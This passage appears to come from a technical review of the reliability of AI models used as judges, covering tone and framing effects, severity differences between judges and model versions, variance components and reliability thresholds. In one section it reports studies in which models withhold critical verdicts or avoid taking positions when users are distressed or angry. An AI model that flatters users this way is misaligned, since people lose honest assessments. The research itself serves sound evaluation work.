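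The effect is mostly a judge-specific shift in severity, so it belongs in a judge-by-tone term of the Rasch model. For DeepSeek, the rude and deferential tones would both have positive severity relative to the neutral tone. A single severity for each tone, averaged over all eight judges, would be too small for DeepSeek and too large for most of the others. The changes in ranking belong in a passage-by-tone interaction, which appears to be small but not zero.

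### When a rude instruction also changes the task

Zhang and Li acknowledge that their rude wordings also discouraged explanations, so a judge might score differently because it reasons less, whatever the tone.

Habibullah and colleagues separated tone from instructions by testing the parts of their "strict" preamble on three open-weight models. The preamble consists of the sentence "You are a HARSH teaching assistant" and two sentences about withholding credit. The first sentence alone changed the average error by less than two points out of 35, compared with a neutral preamble. With both credit sentences added, the error was between 20 and 26 points. The sentence forbidding partial credit alone made two of the models give almost every student zero. A study that treated the whole preamble as tone would have greatly overestimated the effect of tone.

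Zhang and Li also suggest that shifts in severity could explain why earlier studies found that rude prompts sometimes help and sometimes harm. This is less convincing for tasks in which the model doesn't assign scores. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that a threatening tone lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU by 2.05 points, while the other tones made no significant difference. Severity can't explain that drop, because the model was choosing among four answers and not rating anything.

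### Emotional users

A judge may also read about the feelings of the person whose text or actions it evaluates. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked whether they had acted wrongly. Each model first commented on the post as a story about a third party, then received the same post as a message from a user. Another model labelled whether each response implied that the person had been in the wrong.

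When the person being judged was the user, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical verdicts they had given about a third party. The opposite change was much rarer. The models may have withheld some of these verdicts simply because only the third-party version included a request for an evaluation.

The comparison between emotions avoids that problem, because every version addresses the user and none asks for an evaluation. Li and colleagues added a description of the user's recent feelings to the system prompt. On average across the models, loneliness increased the share of withheld verdicts by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Because even joy had an effect, much of the increase may come from mentioning the user's feelings at all, and only about 5 points may be specific to loneliness. An unemotional control sentence,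 such as one about where the user lives, would help to test this.

The size of the effect again depended on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was between 17 and 25 points, depending on the emotion. Claude changed little when the system prompt described the feelings, but the share of its critical verdicts that it withheld rose by 16 points when the user had mentioned in an earlier message that they were distressed. Strictly speaking, these descriptions are conversational framings, because the wording of the post stays the same. In a Rasch model, they would mostly lower severity, by an amount that differs between judges.

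However, a severity parameter would not capture replies that take no position, which would be missing scores in a study of AI judges. Li and colleagues also tested 400 posts with unpopular opinions, and the models often avoided taking a position instead of agreeing. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63.2 percentage points, although this figure rests on only about 38 posts.

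### Confident and hesitant texts

For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and in a hedged style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six AI reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
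| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six judges scored the hedged versions lower than the confident ones, by 0.14 to 0.78 points. Hedging therefore has a main effect, and its size varies by judge, which is an interaction. Hedging can also change decisions. With a threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

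Comparison with the originals suggests that the reviewers penalise hedging more than they reward confidence. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. The hedged versions were also unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. Some of the penalty may be justified. One hedged example changes "preserving" the content to "seeking to preserve" it, which a careful reader could take as a weaker claim.

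Agreement with human reviewers didn't reveal this sensitivity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human scores more closely than the humans agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect), yet it had the strongest preference for confident papers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) similarly concluded that safety judges can mistake apologetic wording for safer content. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), apologies shifted these judges' preferences by up to 98%.

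The effect of confident wording also depends on whether the judge scores answers individually or compares them. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested a judge on 5,120 short factual answers in four languages. Hedging made no meaningful difference when the judge assessed answers one at a time, but when it compared two equally correct answers, it preferred the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Because the answers were equally good, even a slight preference could decide every comparison. The result doesn't show that an assertive wrong answer would beat a hedged correct one.

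An earlier pilot by Datta and Baitalik suggested a large penalty for hedged answers scored individually. The penalty mostly disappeared after they fixed faulty sentence templates, so awkward wording can be mistaken for a tone effect.

### When tone belongs in the score

Hedging can raise scores too. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, added phrases such as "there appears to be" and "Based on the visual information in the image" to 96 answers about images. The average scores from three judges rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Liang and colleagues treat this as a bias because the claims stayed the same. But the judges had flagged more than half of the original answers for describing things that weren't in the image, and a hesitant false claim is arguably less misleading than a confident one. The added phrases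 also mixed hedging with stock introductions, so it is unclear which raised the scores.

Whether hedging should count therefore depends on what the rubric means by accuracy. If accuracy means only that a claim is true, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge probably opened in 1932" should get the same score. If it also means that the stated confidence matches the evidence, the better wording depends on how strong the evidence is.

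Tone also belongs in the score when the task includes how something is said, as in a reply to a bereaved customer or a recorded speech. Human ratings can then help set the target. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, had AI judges compare recordings of the same speakers reading the same sentences in different emotional tones. With ties counted as half a win, human listeners preferred the sad version to the neutral one 22% of the time, and the judges preferred it 40% of the time. Listeners preferred the happy version to the neutral one 41% of the time, and the judges 53%. Removing the judges' penalty for sadness would therefore move them further from the listeners. The listeners didn't share the judges' slight preference for happy speech.

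When tone affects scores on a test that isn't meant to measure it, educational measurement calls it a construct-irrelevant factor. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an AI scoring system for such factors and found it relatively robust to how sophisticated the writing was.

The judge should score content and tone separately when both matter. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), an AI judge compared statistical reports with a correct interpretation and flagged changed facts separately from changed tone, such as celebratory language about a doubtful result.

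Scoring each criterion separately also shows whether tone affects criteria it shouldn't. Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked for scores on soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Wording typical of native speakers raised clarity scores from four of the six reviewers and left the other criteria largely unchanged. Confident wording raised scores for soundness, significance and evidence from all six. A developer can test for such effects by adding the criterion as a facet and estimating its interaction with tone. For evidence, the target severity of a hedged tone is zero unless the hedging changes the claim, but for clarity some penalty may be legitimate.

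## What rater studies of AI judges have measured

Most experiments on framing, order and tone compare average scores or count changed verdicts. In a rater study, several judges score the same texts, and the researchers estimate each judge's severity or how much of the variance in scores comes from each source. These studies have mostly measured differences between judges and, less often, the effect of the instructions' wording. A developer can compare a framing effect with these results.

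### How far judges differ in severity

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays three times. ENEM essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five criteria. Evaluators on public essay-correction websites had already scored the ENEM essays.

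| Judge | Average difference from the human scores | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe of the 12 judges differed by 219 points, while all 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, so a developer who selected a judge by correlation would have picked one that gave scores 147 points lower than the human evaluators did.

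The human scores are a weak reference, because each essay has only one set of them and no record of who gave it. The differences between judges don't depend on that reference. The English essays also have a better one, since two trained raters scored each essay. In each of the four sets of English essays, the two raters' averages differed by 1% of the score range or less, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the set. Eleven judges will spread further than two people, so the study also compares standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the trained raters', although two raters per set give only a rough estimate for humans.

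These are the variance components for the ENEM essays:

| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If we treat the first two rows as the signal and the judge as a random facet, these components give one call to one judge a reliability of Eρ² = 0.72 and Φ = 0.60. Three calls to the same judge raise these values to only 0.77 and 0.63, while one call to each of three judges raises them to 0.89 and 0.82.

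The study's own coefficient treats the judge as fixed, so it measures only whether a judge would repeat its own score. It reaches 0.80 with one call for nine of the judges and with two calls for the other three. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, and changed no judge's average by more than 9 points.

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) estimated how severely ten models and two human raters scored 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. For overall scores, the models' severities ranged from −0.37 logits (ChatGPT 3.5) to 1.25 (Gemini 2.0), and the humans' were −0.81 and −0.20. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

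A model's severity depended on what it was scoring. DeepSeek V3 was 0.30 logits more lenient than the average of all raters on task completion, but 0.54 logits more severe on language use. On one email-writing task, ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 4.30 out of 6 and Gemini 2.0 averaged 2.37. On the other, they averaged 3.13 and 3.10. A correction for severity based on the first task would have made scores on the second less accurate.

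### How new versions change severity

*LLM Judges as Raters* includes five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider.

| Older and newer model | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes are larger than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet first became more lenient and then much more severe, so the direction of one update doesn't predict the direction of the next. The study used one hosting service, so part of each change may come from the service's software rather than the model. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 before the model could score the English essays.

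Agreement with human scores changed in four of the study's five comparisons, and the fifth was inconclusive. The study had predicted that severity would change but agreement would not, which would make new versions hard to notice. Even when agreement changes, it does not show the direction or size of a shift in severity, which a developer needs to know to correct the scores.

A more direct check is to score the same essays with both versions and test the average difference. In simulations that resampled the study's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

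### Correcting severity with human-scored essays

The study also tested how well human-scored essays can correct a judge's scores. It estimated a correction from one group of ENEM essays and applied it to 400 others. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of the corrected scores, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
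| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and stretch the scale | 100 | 154 |
| Match each percentile to the human scores | 100 | 178 |

Subtracting the average difference yields most of its gain with ten essays. The last method does worse because 100 essays are too few to estimate all its values.

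Correcting for a judge's general severity doesn't remove its disagreements with people about particular essays, so many individual results are still wrong. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human scores. Correcting for its average difference from those scores cut that to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

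A judge's severity may also depend on the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points higher than the human evaluators did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because some essays with very high human scores got them partly by chance, and a second rater would usually score those lower. The English essays allow a fairer test, in which the essays are sorted by one human rater's scores and the judges are compared with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. A developer should check whether a constant correction fits before relying on it.

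Re-anchoring each version on 100 essays, which applies a constant correction to its scores, reduced the spurious 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points between repetitions.

### Other predictions that failed

*LLM Judges as Raters* set its main hypotheses before collecting data. One hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with human scores. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test was not sensitive enough to rule out smaller real effects.

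Another prediction was that a judge's scores, averaged over repeated calls, would be as close to a human rater's scores as a second trained rater's scores would be. The best judge's averaged scores were that close on only one of the four English sets.

Another hypothesis in the study was that AI judges would show more halo than people. Halo is the influence of a general impression of an essay on its score for every criterion. The planned comparison, which used different tests for judges and humans, weakly supported the hypothesis. But when both scored the same criteria on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters, so the question remains open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo, from 0.31 to 0.16 on a correlation scale. Separate calls might also keep a text's style, including its tone, from influencing its accuracy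 score, but the study didn't test this.

### Disagreement about particular texts

In Messing's study of safety judgments, the differences between judges were mostly interactions. Four models answered 36 requests from 12 hazard categories, giving 141 usable replies. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled every reply safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

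| Source | Share on the ordinary scale | Share on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reply by judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Runs and remaining noise | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Replies in the same hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Reply by wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| All other sources | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The judges disagreed mainly about which replies were unsafe. These disagreements partly cancel in a benchmark's average score, but they matter a great deal to a developer who has to act on single replies. If we treat the judge as a random facet and the differences between replies and between hazard categories as the signal, the ordinary shares give an Eρ² of about 0.22 for one call. Three calls to one judge would raise it to 0.28, while one call to each of three judges would raise it to 0.44.

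*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* has a similar result for seven models and two human raters. It analyses 120 Chinese-language essays, seemingly the same ones Jiao and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent. The table shows the paper's variance components for overall scores in the two task types.

| Source | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
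|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Rater by task | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Remaining variance | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

The AI raters differed less than the humans in average severity, but their scores were less reliable. With two raters and two tasks of each type, Eρ² was 0.71 for the AI raters and 0.81 for the humans. Most of the gap comes from the remaining variance. Because each rater scored each essay only once, this variance combines raters' reactions to particular essays with chance. The variance between human raters is also uncertain because it is estimated from only two people.

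For one AI rater scoring one email, reliability is 0.65 if the email task is a fixed facet and 0.29 if it is random.

People and AI judges may have trouble with different texts even when they agree about quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 17 small open-weight language models scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted one many-facet Rasch model to these scores and another to scores from eight people. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The researchers also measured how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion by averaging the absolute differences between actual and expected scores, and this measure correlated at only 0.15 between the AI judges and the people.

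Noise may explain part of that low correlation, because each value averages only 8 or 17 differences. But the models also had systematically more trouble than people with factual consistency and less with coherence. When the researchers compared only the three human experts with the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but still only 0.09 for difficulty. All the models used a single prompt, so the study can't show whether a different framing would make other summaries hard to judge.

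### Why the shares depend on the base rate and the scale

The judges in Messing's safety study called 94% of the replies safe. When the base rate is that high, a wording effect looks small on the probability scale. Suppose a wording lowers the log-odds of a "safe" verdict by 1. A reply with a 50% chance of a safe verdict drops 23 points to 27%, while one with a 94% chance drops 9 points to 85%. Variance depends on the square of the shift, so the same wording adds about seven times as much variance at 50% as at 94%. The total variance of a verdict is only 4.4 times as large at 50% (0.25 compared with 0.056), so the wording also accounts for a larger share of it.

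The log-odds scale avoids this problem but magnifies small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. In the log-odds analysis, the noise in a single verdict is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29. If that is 1.8% of the total variance, the reply-by-judge component, at 87%, is about 159, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 13 logits. The component can be this large because each judge gave 120 verdicts on each reply and nearly always repeated itself. Log-odds of 5 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9994%, which hardly differ in practice, but the 7-logit gap adds a lot of variance. The 87% share therefore mainly reflects how consistently each judge repeated its own verdict, and doesn't mean that the judges disagreed twice as often as the 44% suggests.

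The type of verdict also changes the shares. Messing had the same three judges rate political texts from 1 to 5 and also compare them two at a time.

| Source | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the same category | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Item by judge | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Judge | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Runs and remaining noise | 9.1% | 31.4% |
| Item by wording | 2.8% | 3.7% |

In the comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first text 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the settings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 55% to 71% of the time. Position bias probably explains part of the large judge component. In a pilot, the judges chose the second text about 81% of the time. Messing then balanced the order of the texts and added a term for position, but the judges still chose the second text 66% of the time.

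### What the D-study recommended

Messing projected in a D-study that doubling the number of replies would cut the error variance of the average safety benchmark score by 38.7%. Using one judge instead of three would increase it by 106%, and adding five runs would change it by less than 0.1%. Messing therefore recommended adding replies and keeping several judges.

The recommendation depends on whether the judge gives ratings or comparisons. For the political texts, going from three judges to one would increase the error variance by 23% with ratings and by 101% with comparisons. A developer should therefore run the pilot with the type of verdict the judge will give. In a test on these texts, the main sources of variance were the same in a pilot with 30 items and three wordings as in the full study. The pilot's projected error variance was within 5.8% of the full study's for comparisons but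 25.5% too low for ratings.

Messing also used human judgments to test whether averaging improves accuracy. Nine people and three AI judges decided which country each of 50 responses favoured. AI verdicts from a single combination of wording, judge and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. Accuracy was 100% for the one-third of responses whose verdicts varied least between settings and 54.6% for the one-third whose verdicts varied most, so unstable verdicts are good candidates for human review.

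### What rewording the instructions changes

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested a second, independently written rubric in each language and compared the 11 judges' severity rankings under the two rubrics. Kendall's τ was 0.89 in Portuguese, above the study's cut-off of 0.8, but 0.56 in English. Of the 55 pairs of judges, about 3 changed order in Portuguese and 12 in English.

A small wording effect may be enough to explain the English result. The study gives the judges' spread under both rubrics for one English set. Under the original rubric, nine of the 11 judges on that set differed by no more than 7% of the score range, so small shifts could reorder them. Kendall's τ also doesn't change when all the judges' scores shift by the same amount, so it can't measure how far the new wording moved the scores in either language.

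Changing the requested output made a larger difference. When judges gave an ENEM essay one total score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or about 140 points. Some judges became more severe and others more lenient.

Subasic and colleagues found much less stability across wordings. They tested five models on 12 datasets, using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each type of judgment. Agreement between wordings depended on both the model and the question. For Kimi-K2.5, agreement was 0.90 when judging whether an answer was supported by the evidence, but 0.15 when judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. GPT-oss-120B's agreement on the second question was 0.60.

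Differences in meaning between the paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of this. When Subasic and colleagues gave the same paraphrases to ten human annotators, agreement was 0.80. Paraphrases that were closer in meaning, as measured by a language model, didn't produce more consistent scores.

Subasic and colleagues report agreement statistics rather than variance components, so the low agreement could come from a constant shift or from an interaction. The measure also treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5.

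### Small wording variance and large framing effects

Wording accounted for about 5% of the variance in Messing's safety study, but in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a false note from an expert overturned 31% of the judges' correct verdicts. These results are compatible because a facet's variance component depends on which of its values the researchers sampled.

Messing tested a benchmark's original instruction and a language model's paraphrases of it, all meant to elicit the same judgment in the same format. Messing calls the estimate for wording a lower bound, since paraphrases by one model may resemble each other more than instructions written by different people. A false expert's note differs from these paraphrases because it asserts a verdict. Larger changes can have far larger effects even without asserting a verdict, as in an earlier study Messing cites, where formatting alone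 changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The constructed study shows how much the framing component depends on the framings sampled. If one of *k* framings lowers scores by *d* points and the others have no effect, the framing component is *d*²/*k*. The other components in the table are unchanged.

| Framings in the constructed study | Framing component | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
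| Four neutral | 0.00 | 0% |
| Three neutral, one that lowers scores by 0.45 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Three neutral, one that lowers scores by 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Nine neutral, one that lowers scores by 1 | 0.10 | 10% |

The judge is the same in every row. A developer who tests only neutral framings would find no effect. Adding six more neutral framings to the third design would make the same harmful framing look less than half as important. Reports should therefore list the values used to estimate a variance component and give a separate severity for any framing that could do serious harm.

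Messing uses real data to show the same dependence for judges. Three groups of three judges labelled the same 24 safety replies under the same design. The reply-by-judge interaction made up 23.8% of the variance for the original judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 60.6% for the group of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of replies also mattered, as the original judges' share was 44% when all 141 replies were included.

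An effect's share of the variance also depends on the other facets in the study. In Messing's safety data, the reply-by-wording interaction looks small next to the disagreement between judges. But that disagreement doesn't count as error for a developer who will use only one judge. The interaction then makes up about 12% of what remains (4.0 out of 32.5), although its size hasn't changed.

### Which facets the studies crossed

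| Study | AI judges | Conditions varied |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety study | 3 | judge, wording, temperature, run |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | 12 | judge, run; rubric wording, output and temperature on smaller sets |
| Subasic and colleagues | 5 | judge, wording |
| *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* | 7 | judge, writing task |
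| Jiao and colleagues | 10 | judge, writing task, criterion |
| *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* | 17 | judge, criterion |

None of these six studies crosses conversational framing, turn order and tone in one rater model. Messing's comparison of political texts comes closest. It crosses wording with judge and temperature and adjusts for position, but it doesn't vary the stated author or the tone.

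A developer can't fill this gap by adding up effects from separate experiments, because those experiments used different judges, texts and scales, and the facets may interact. For example, Brown and colleagues found that an expert's note had about half its usual effect when it appeared among the agent's own messages, so the effect of a framing can depend on its position. The constructed study sets the interaction between framing and order to zero for simplicity, and none of the six studies tests whether that is realistic.

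## Setting reliability thresholds before deployment

The acceptable amount of error depends on how the scores will be used, so a developer can't tell from published rater studies alone whether a particular judge is reliable enough. A score used to help pick one of two chatbots for further testing can contain more error than one used to decide whether a medical reply reaches a patient. The developer should therefore identify the decision first, then choose a measure that suits it.

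| Decision | Harmful error | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rank replies or systems | a changed order | Eρ² |
| Report a level of quality | a changed score | Φ, or the standard error in points |
| Pass or fail single replies | a score on the wrong side of the pass mark | standard error near the pass mark, share of replies misclassified |
| Estimate how often a system fails | more wrong verdicts in one direction than in the other | rates of wrong passes and wrong failures |

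The Eρ² of 0.70 in the constructed study applies only to the ranking of single replies. A ranking of systems requires a separate Eρ², with systems as the objects of measurement and replies as a facet. That facet is random because other questions might have put the systems in a different order.

Suppose the developer in that study sets a pass mark of 3.5, and one reply has a universe score of 3.8. It should pass, with 0.3 points to spare. But the standard error of one call is 0.58 points, so the pass mark is only about half a standard error away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reply fails about 30% of the time. Averaging over two framings, two orders and two tones lowers the standard error to 0.36 and the chance of failing to 20%. (A single call returns a whole number, so the normal distribution is only an approximation there.)

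We can extend this calculation to all 200 replies if their universe scores are normally distributed around 3.0. With one call per reply, the judge misclassifies about 35 replies, with 22 wrong passes and 13 wrong failures. Wrong passes are more common because more replies lie just below the pass mark than just above it. With eight calls per reply, the total falls to about 23. These figures are averages over many possible choices of conditions. If all 200 replies share one severe framing, most errors will be wrong failures.

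Reliability coefficients are least useful for estimating a failure rate. Suppose 2% of a system's replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 6.7% of all replies, more than three times the true rate. A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true rate, since (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%. But if a new framing raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the same correction gives 3.2%, even though the true rate is still 2%. When failures are rare, the developer has to measure the judge's error rates under every framing that will occur in use.

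### Where 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come from

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.7 acceptable and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychometrician Jum Nunnally. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found that Nunnally recommended 0.7 only for the early stages of research, where a rough instrument saves time. He asked for 0.8 in basic research and at least 0.9, preferably 0.95, where important decisions depend on a person's exact score.

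Later authors mostly dropped these distinctions. Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 40 articles that cited Nunnally for the 0.7 cut-off. Only four used it for developing a scale or for early research.

Even with Nunnally's distinctions, no fixed reliability cut-off suits every set of replies. If the variance between replies in the constructed study falls from 0.60 to 0.20, Φ for one call drops from 0.64 to 0.37 even though the judge hasn't changed. Its standard error is still 0.58, and the reply at 3.8 still fails 30% of the time.

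The next table reverses the calculation. It sets Φ to each cut-off and shows how often a reply 0.3 points above the pass mark would fail.

| Φ | Nunnally's purpose | Failures, reply variance 0.60 | Failures, reply variance 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | early research | 28% | 15% |
| 0.80 | basic research | 22% | 9% |
| 0.90 | minimum for important decisions about individuals | 12% | 2% |
| 0.95 | desirable for such decisions | 5% | 0.2% |

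A judge that reaches 0.80 on similar replies makes fewer of these errors than one that reaches 0.90 on varied replies. This supports *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015), which calls it misguided to accept a test as precise enough to measure individuals because its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. Researchers need the standard error to judge that precision. Nunnally also used the standard error to argue for a high standard, noting that even at a reliability of 0.90 it is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores.

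### Thresholds for automated essay scoring

Educational testing has a second set of cut-offs, written for software that scores essays. They come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, who intended their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. There are three main criteria:

- The automated scores should agree with human scores at 0.70 or higher, measured by a correlation or by quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that penalises large disagreements more heavily.
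- This agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The automated and human averages should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

This 0.70 is a correlation between two sets of scores, whereas Nunnally's is a reliability. The reasoning behind it is that two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.70 share about half of their variance (0.70² = 0.49). A reliability of 0.70 means that 70% of the variance is signal.

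The human scores also limit how closely a judge can agree with them. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.60, a judge that perfectly predicted the average of many such raters would correlate with one of them at only √0.60 = 0.77, so a judge at 0.70 would be close to the maximum. If the raters correlate at 0.90, the maximum is 0.95, and 0.70 is well below it.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* applies all three thresholds to automated scoring of state reading and writing tests. It also requires the software's exact agreement with human scores to be no more than 5.25 points below the agreement between two humans. All the items met these criteria. The agency also had humans score 28.2% of about 9.7 million responses in spring 2024, including a random tenth, unusual responses and those on which the software had low confidence. Staff reviewed the software's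 performance every day.

Texas's thresholds are an official precedent, but they apply to essays from a known population of students, with trained raters as the reference. A developer who uses them for an AI judge of chatbot replies has to justify them again for that use.

They can also miss poor scoring. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes a test item on which the software had a kappa of 0.86 and an average 0.01 standard deviations from the human average, but a PRMSE of 0.25. PRMSE compares the software's squared error in predicting the expected human score with the error from giving every response the average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over the average.

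To find out how high PRMSE needs to be, Casabianca and colleagues added noise to the automated scores for one item in an English test taken by 11,532 students. They then counted how many students got the same overall performance level as they did with human scoring.

| PRMSE of the item | Same level, 32-item test | Same level, 16-item test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.788 | 98.5% | 97.6% |
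| 0.701 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.528 | 97.3% | 90.5% |

Equally noisy scoring did more harm in the shorter test, where the item made up more of the total score. Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.70 and recommend judging values between 0.70 and about 0.95 by the item's weight and the consequences for the test taker. An AI judge that passes or fails a single reply is the extreme case, because no other items dilute its error.

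### Why a coefficient from one prompt can't describe the judge

When one judge scores a set of replies with one prompt, the data contain no variation in judges or prompts. This is why Zhu found nearly identical KR-20 values for an error-prone judge and the correct verdicts, although the closeness was partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors clustered in certain responses and questions, which made its verdicts look more consistent and raised KR-20 to 0.522. In simulations, a judge with 20% errors scored slightly higher (0.457) than one with 10% errors (0.451) because it judged a more varied set of answers.

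Zhu makes a similar criticism of a version of Φ for pass marks, written Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark. It is the average squared distance of the universe scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for the observed scores. In the constructed study, with an average of 3.0, a pass mark of 3.5 and one call:

Φ(λ) = (0.60 + 0.5²) / (0.60 + 0.5² + 0.34) = 0.71

One call puts about 35 of the 200 replies on the wrong side of the mark, so about 82% of the decisions agree with the universe scores, not 71%. Zhu found larger gaps with real verdicts, in which a response passed if it met enough of ten criteria.

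| Criteria needed to pass | Judge's correct decisions | Φ(λ) for the judge | Φ(λ) for the correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.608 | 0.673 |

At the two lower pass marks, the judge has a higher Φ(λ) than a scorer that makes no mistakes. The error-free scorer gets less than 1 because Φ(λ) treats the ten criteria as a sample, so the possibility that ten other criteria might have given a different result counts as error. Φ(λ) is therefore useful for estimating whether a pass would hold under a new checklist, but it is a poor measure of whether the judge applied the existing one correctly.

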